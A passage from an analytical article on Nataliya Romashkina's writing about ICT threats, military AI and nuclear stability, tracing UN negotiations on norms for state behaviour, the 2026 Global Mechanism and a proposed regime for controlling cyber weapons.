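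The volume's unsigned introduction also states that AI could either strengthen or undermine stability. It adds that traditional arms control cannot deal with AI, a claim Romashkina and Stefanovich do not make in their chapter.

In the 2026 chapter, Romashkina and Stefanovich barely discuss the danger at the center of her earlier work, and they do not examine what would happen if an enemy fed false data to an AI system that supports nuclear decisions. Stefanovich had warned about this in the 2023 book. He expected AI to improve early warning by combining data from many sensors, but he thought that dependence on it would make computer attacks more dangerous. An officer might remain formally in charge while relying entirely on the machine's assessment. Stefanovich considered fully automated retaliation technically possible and thought that computer attacks on such a system would pose "completely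 apocalyptic risks". The 2026 chapter, by contrast, mentions autonomous command systems as a way to ensure that launch orders arrive under any conditions. These systems would deliver orders rather than decide to give them, but they would still be dangerous if they passed on false ones.

Stefanovich's *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), published a year before his joint chapter with Romashkina, considered rapid technological progress alongside worsening international relations. Judging by its title, it puts more weight on the dangers than the chapter does.

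In the chapter, the authors are also cautious about human control over nuclear weapons. They quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who considers it "currently inappropriate" to replace humans in decisions on nuclear use, and they note that Russian policy reserves the decision for the president. The word "currently" leaves room for a different policy later, but they don't comment on it. They criticize the Biden administration for seeking international support for human control without, in their opinion, considering every possible consequence for nuclear forces. They don't say which consequences they mean.

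Romashkina's writing on AI and deterrence is about military use. The 2019 article, section 4.1 and the 2026 chapter do not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, or the possibility that an AI system could escape human control on its own. The closest passage in these books is by Stefanovich, who worried in 2023 that hackers could cause an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle to go out of control. He also thought it difficult to predict how "nuclear robots" from rival countries would behave if they collided.

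## Her proposals for international rules and the forums where she presented them

In chapter 1 of the 2023 book, Romashkina treats the UN as the main forum for agreeing rules on hostile uses of ICT. Her history begins in 1998, when Russia proposed a joint presidential statement with the United States calling for a ban on "information weapons". The Americans accepted only a general sentence about the good and bad effects of the information revolution. Russia then took the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that December, but the text no longer included the proposed ban, any mention of military use or a comparison with weapons of mass destruction.

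Russia introduced a new resolution almost every year after that, and from 2005 to 2008 only the United States voted against them. Small groups of government experts did the detailed work. The first group, from 15 states, failed to agree on a report in 2005. Russia, China, Brazil and others wanted to discuss military uses of ICT, while the United States, Britain, Germany and France wanted to discuss only crime and terrorism. Russia also wanted to cover harmful content. The United States softened its position on military uses after the change of president in 2009, and later groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

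Romashkina considers the 2015 report the most important, but she writes incorrectly that the experts adopted "Rules of Conduct" in paragraph 12. In that paragraph they only noted a proposal for a code of conduct from Russia, China and four Central Asian states. Their own eleven voluntary norms are in paragraph 13. The difference matters because the proposed code would have barred states from using ICT to undermine another country's "political, economic and social stability", and the experts did not agree to that.

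The next expert group failed in 2017. Romashkina thinks the main reason was a dispute between Russia and the United States over the right of self-defense against computer attacks. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel bodies: a closed group of 25 experts, which the United States had proposed, and a Russian-backed working group open to every UN member.

### The 13 norms and the 2021 reports

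Resolution 73/27, which created the working group, also recommended 13 norms of state behavior. They include protecting supply chains and reporting software flaws, the two rules that Markov wants to reword. Romashkina counts 119 votes for the resolution and 45 against, with nearly all Western states opposed. Those states had already accepted the 11 norms of 2015, but Russia had reworded and added to them for the resolution. The 13 norms therefore had much less support than the resolution's passage suggests, and the expert group that reported in 2021 worked from the original 11.

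Romashkina and colleagues give two dates for the resolution. The General Assembly adopted it on 5 December 2018, the date in Romashkina's table of votes. The book's introduction gives 11 December, which is probably when the UN issued the text. Romashkina makes a similar slip with resolution 68/243, which she dates to January 2014 in one place and, correctly, to 27 December 2013 in another.

The working group approved its report on 12 March 2021. Arbatov gives this date in the foreword, while Romashkina gives only the year. Arbatov writes that all 193 UN members approved the report unanimously. More exactly, the group adopted it by consensus, meaning no state blocked it. Romashkina dates the parallel expert report to June 2021, although the experts agreed on it on 28 May.

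In December 2021 the General Assembly also adopted a joint Russian-American resolution by consensus. Romashkina emphasizes that the UN talks then continued through the crisis of 2022. Bilateral talks ended, and she blames the United States, accusing it of abandoning the 2021 understandings "under the pretext" of Russia's military operation in Ukraine. She does not mention the obvious alternative explanation, that the invasion itself destroyed the basis for cooperation.

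### Binding rules or existing law

Russia wants a treaty that would create new legal obligations for states, arguing that voluntary norms are too weak and that existing law was written for other kinds of conflict. Romashkina adds that states now have few clear incentives to follow the norms. She also thinks the aim should be to prevent conflicts waged through ICT, and she fears that rules for fighting them would make them legitimate.

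The United States and its allies answer that the UN Charter and other existing law already apply, and that states should first gain experience in handling incidents. *There and Back Again* (Lumiste, 2024), a study of Russian policy, describes a continuing split between Russia and Western states over whether international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to cyberspace. A new treaty could weaken existing protections if governments took it to mean that no law had applied before.

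The two sides disagree even more over Russia's wish to cover content as well. Western governments fear that content rules would help states censor journalists and political opponents. A government could call almost any foreign criticism a threat to its stability. The proposed code of conduct included a rule that people should have the same rights online as offline, but it allowed the limits on free expression found in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

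In an article on forming an international regime for information security, the Russian scholars Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025) argue that the United States avoids binding agreements because it wants no limits on its own propaganda. They cite the reach of Hollywood, American news media and social networks. The United States could lose some of that reach under content rules, but this does not show that American negotiators rejected the rules for that reason.

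Romashkina makes one practical suggestion that avoids much of this dispute. States can voluntarily submit their views on how international law applies to ICT to an online portal run by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. She proposes a common format for these submissions and the use of machine learning to compare them. Researchers would also check the submissions against what officials and experts say at conferences, which may include concerns missing from the official texts. This could show where governments already agree, though she accepts that politics would still affect what they submit.

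### The UN talks in 2026

The working group that continued the talks after 2021 finished in July 2025. Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security* that its members agreed by consensus to create the UN's first permanent body on the subject. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16. Diplomats call the body the Global Mechanism for short.

At the first meeting of the Global Mechanism's organisational session, on 30 March 2026, Russia complained about how the UN had selected the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, but did not oppose her, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia and Iran also asked for changes to the agenda, and Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the session ended without agreement on it.

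The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July. Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by the National Association of International Information Security (NAIIS), a Russian organization founded in 2018 to support state policy in this field. Russia also offered a more modest plan for cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries. The European Union called for "concrete action" and a cyberspace that is "open, free, stable and secure", according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The main disagreement in Romashkina's history therefore remains, but it now has a permanent forum. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the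 smaller thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026.

### The proposed control regime

The book's unsigned conclusion contains a plan for controlling ICT weapons through the UN. The authors write that such a regime could include:

- measures to build confidence and security between states
- a ban on ICT attacks against specific targets, especially nuclear ones
- limits on offensive ICT capabilities, or giving them up
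- controls on the spread of ICT weapons
- international norms for preventing and ending cyber conflicts
- a convention banning malicious uses of ICT in the field of nuclear weapons

The convention would not restrict nuclear weapons themselves. It would protect them, and the systems that control them, from computer attacks.

These measures differ greatly in difficulty. Governments can exchange contact details or explain their policies without revealing much. The UN already has a directory of national contact points, which Russia wants to improve. Limits on offensive capabilities are far harder to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state can copy malicious code in seconds and hide it on an ordinary computer. The authors admit in their introduction that verifying such limits "may seem insoluble", and they offer no method. They also do not define an ICT weapon precisely enough for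 a treaty.

A ban on certain targets avoids some of these problems because states would not have to count weapons, only agree on which systems are off limits. Proving a violation would still be difficult, but a government that found malicious code in its missile-warning network would at least have a clear rule to invoke.

Romashkina wrote about the same subject on her own in *Международно-правовой режим контроля над кибероружием в будущем миропорядке* ("An international legal regime for controlling cyber weapons in the future world order", 2023), published in the journal *Дипломатическая служба* ("Diplomatic Service"). She argued that experts had until recently discussed many ICT dangers only in theory, and that the war in Ukraine had brought reports of cyber weapons being used. She called on the great powers to act before a conflict in information space became a global one. The title refers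 to "control" of cyber weapons but the abstract refers to their "prohibition", which is a very different aim because a control regime can allow states to keep some weapons.

### A list of protected nuclear systems

The authors also want foreign ministries to agree on lists of critical infrastructure belonging to nuclear forces. States would treat an attempt to affect anything on a list through ICT as an attempted disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. The attacker would face unspecified "appropriate consequences", presumably including nuclear retaliation.

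Such a list could deter a government from planting malicious code in a rival's warning or command systems during peacetime. Russia and the United States already treat some such attacks as strategic, and with an agreed list each side would know more exactly where the danger is. The list could also discourage spying on these systems, since spying software can look like preparation for sabotage.

The threat would have little effect on a terrorist group or a third country that wanted Russia and the United States to fight, and it would not stop an accidental infection. The list would also be hard to draw up, because a detailed one could show an enemy which systems matter most, while a vague one would leave the boundary unclear. Many satellites and communication lines serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If states left them out, attackers might consider them permitted targets, but including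 them could turn an ordinary wartime attack on communications into a nuclear crisis.

The greatest weakness is the chance of blaming the wrong country. Suppose Russian technicians find malicious code at a listed missile-warning station, and the traces point to the United States but could be a false flag. Without a list, Russian leaders could remove the code, protest and investigate, but a list would publicly commit them to treating the intrusion like the start of a nuclear war. Holding back would make the threat less credible, and carrying it out could mean attacking a country that had done nothing. The list would also give a third party an easy way to provoke a war.

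The authors do not say how certain a government must be before it responds, or whether it must first consult the suspected attacker. Romashkina's chapter contains material for a safer version. She lists attribution and advance notice of countermeasures among the questions UN negotiators still have to settle. She also describes a Russian proposal, which President Putin repeated in 2020 and 2021, for an agreement with the United States on preventing incidents in information space. Earlier discussions of such an agreement used accords on incidents at sea and in the air as a model. A duty to consult would help most when technicians find malicious code in peacetime, and much less during a missile alarm.

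The proposal also fits poorly with Russia's position at the UN. Romashkina notes that Russia opposes blaming states without evidence. She also lists NATO's readiness to invoke collective defense after a cyberattack among the factors that reduce strategic stability. Yet under the book's proposal, even a failed computer attack could count as an attempted nuclear first strike. NATO has said that only some cyberattacks would trigger collective defense.

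### Arbatov's doubts

In his foreword to the book, Arbatov is skeptical of its main recommendation. He thinks it "hardly realistic" to expect specific agreements soon on using ICT to influence other states' politics and security. He sees no clear way to extend arms control to cyber weapons. He also describes the 2021 report as a set of general political provisions that states may apply voluntarily and that are far from what they do in secret.

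He still wants diplomats and experts to keep talking. He thinks abandoning traditional limits on nuclear and other weapons would rule out any future cooperation on information warfare. He therefore puts nuclear arms control first, whereas Romashkina and her co-authors want work on an ICT regime to continue at the UN at the same time.

Romashkina and her co-authors see grounds for optimism in states' shared vulnerability to computer attacks. The countries with the most advanced technology have the most to lose, so they have a reason to accept limits. Past crises, they add, have sometimes pushed states toward agreement. But vulnerability can also encourage states to prepare attacks of their own. Romashkina and her co-authors write that advanced countries secretly establish positions in other countries' critical networks.

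Events since 2023 partly support both sides. The creation of the Global Mechanism shows that rivals can still agree on a place to talk. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a binding convention on cybercrime, which Russia had long sought. But the convention deals with crime and police cooperation, and no treaty limits the military use of ICT, so Arbatov has been right on that point so far.

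### Seminars, articles and forum talks

Romashkina has presented her views to Russian and American audiences, though often only the title of a talk is publicly available. She gave a report at a Moscow seminar on Russia and the United States in cyberspace, organized by the Russian International Affairs Council and the EastWest Institute, an American organization that promoted contacts between rival powers. IMEMO's *Nataliya Romashkina made a report on the International seminar* gives neither a date nor a summary of her remarks. It lists her as head of the Information Security Problems Group, and the EastWest Institute closed in early 2021, so the seminar probably took place between about 2015 and 2020.

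Her article for the Stimson Center's report on American-Russian military dialogue is also undated in IMEMO's announcement. "Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability: A New Format" covers new technology, its effect on stability, and talks between states. In section 4.1 of the 2023 book, Romashkina uses the phrase "a new format" to introduce Russian and American contacts from September 2020 to December 2021, so the article may date from around the end of that period.

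The fullest record of one of her talks comes from the forum that NAIIS (НАМИБ in Russian) held in Moscow from 18 to 20 September 2023, with more than 250 participants from 20 countries. The association's *Сборник докладов участников XVII Международного форума* ("Collected papers of the 17th International Forum") contains her text on how international law applies to ICT in outer space. She repeated her questions about satellite intelligence for Ukraine and warned that a computer attack on a missile-warning satellite could increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

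She wrongly told the forum that international space law contains no limits on destructive activity. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires states to follow the UN Charter in space. The treaty leaves large gaps, including on conventional anti-satellite weapons, and her complaint would have been stronger if she had limited it to those.

Only two of her six recommendations concerned international cooperation: adding satellites to the agenda of talks on information security, and working with Russia's partners in two regional security organizations. The other four would strengthen Russia's own defenses, for example with more satellites and larger military units for information security. Her proposals to the forum focused more on national military strength than on the UN regime in the book.

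IMEMO's undated notice *Candidate of Politics Science Nataliya Romashkina report on the International Scientific Forum* could refer to the 2023 forum of that name or to another in the series.

On 10 August 2024 the website of *International Affairs*, a Russian Foreign Ministry magazine, published her article "Resuming the Dialogue on Strategic Stability: New Threats and New Approaches". IMEMO's notice gives no summary, but the title calls for the renewed dialogue she had supported in the book.

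In her latest known talk, on 19 June 2025, she spoke on "Global Security, Strategic Stability and Cyber Technologies" at a conference on security and sustainable development. IMEMO's *International Scientific and Practical Conference on Security and Best Practices* (2025) does not name the host or describe her argument, but it calls her head of the Information Security Problems Group. The most recent earlier evidence that she led the group dates from August 2024. Her known work from 2026 is the chapter on military AI that she wrote with Stefanovich.

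None of these appearances was an advisory post. Her only documented advisory role was with the Duma's Defense Committee in 2007. There is no evidence that she served in a Russian delegation to the UN. In the 2023 book she attributes several judgments about the negotiations to "Russian participants", which suggests that she followed the talks as a scholar rather than as a participant.
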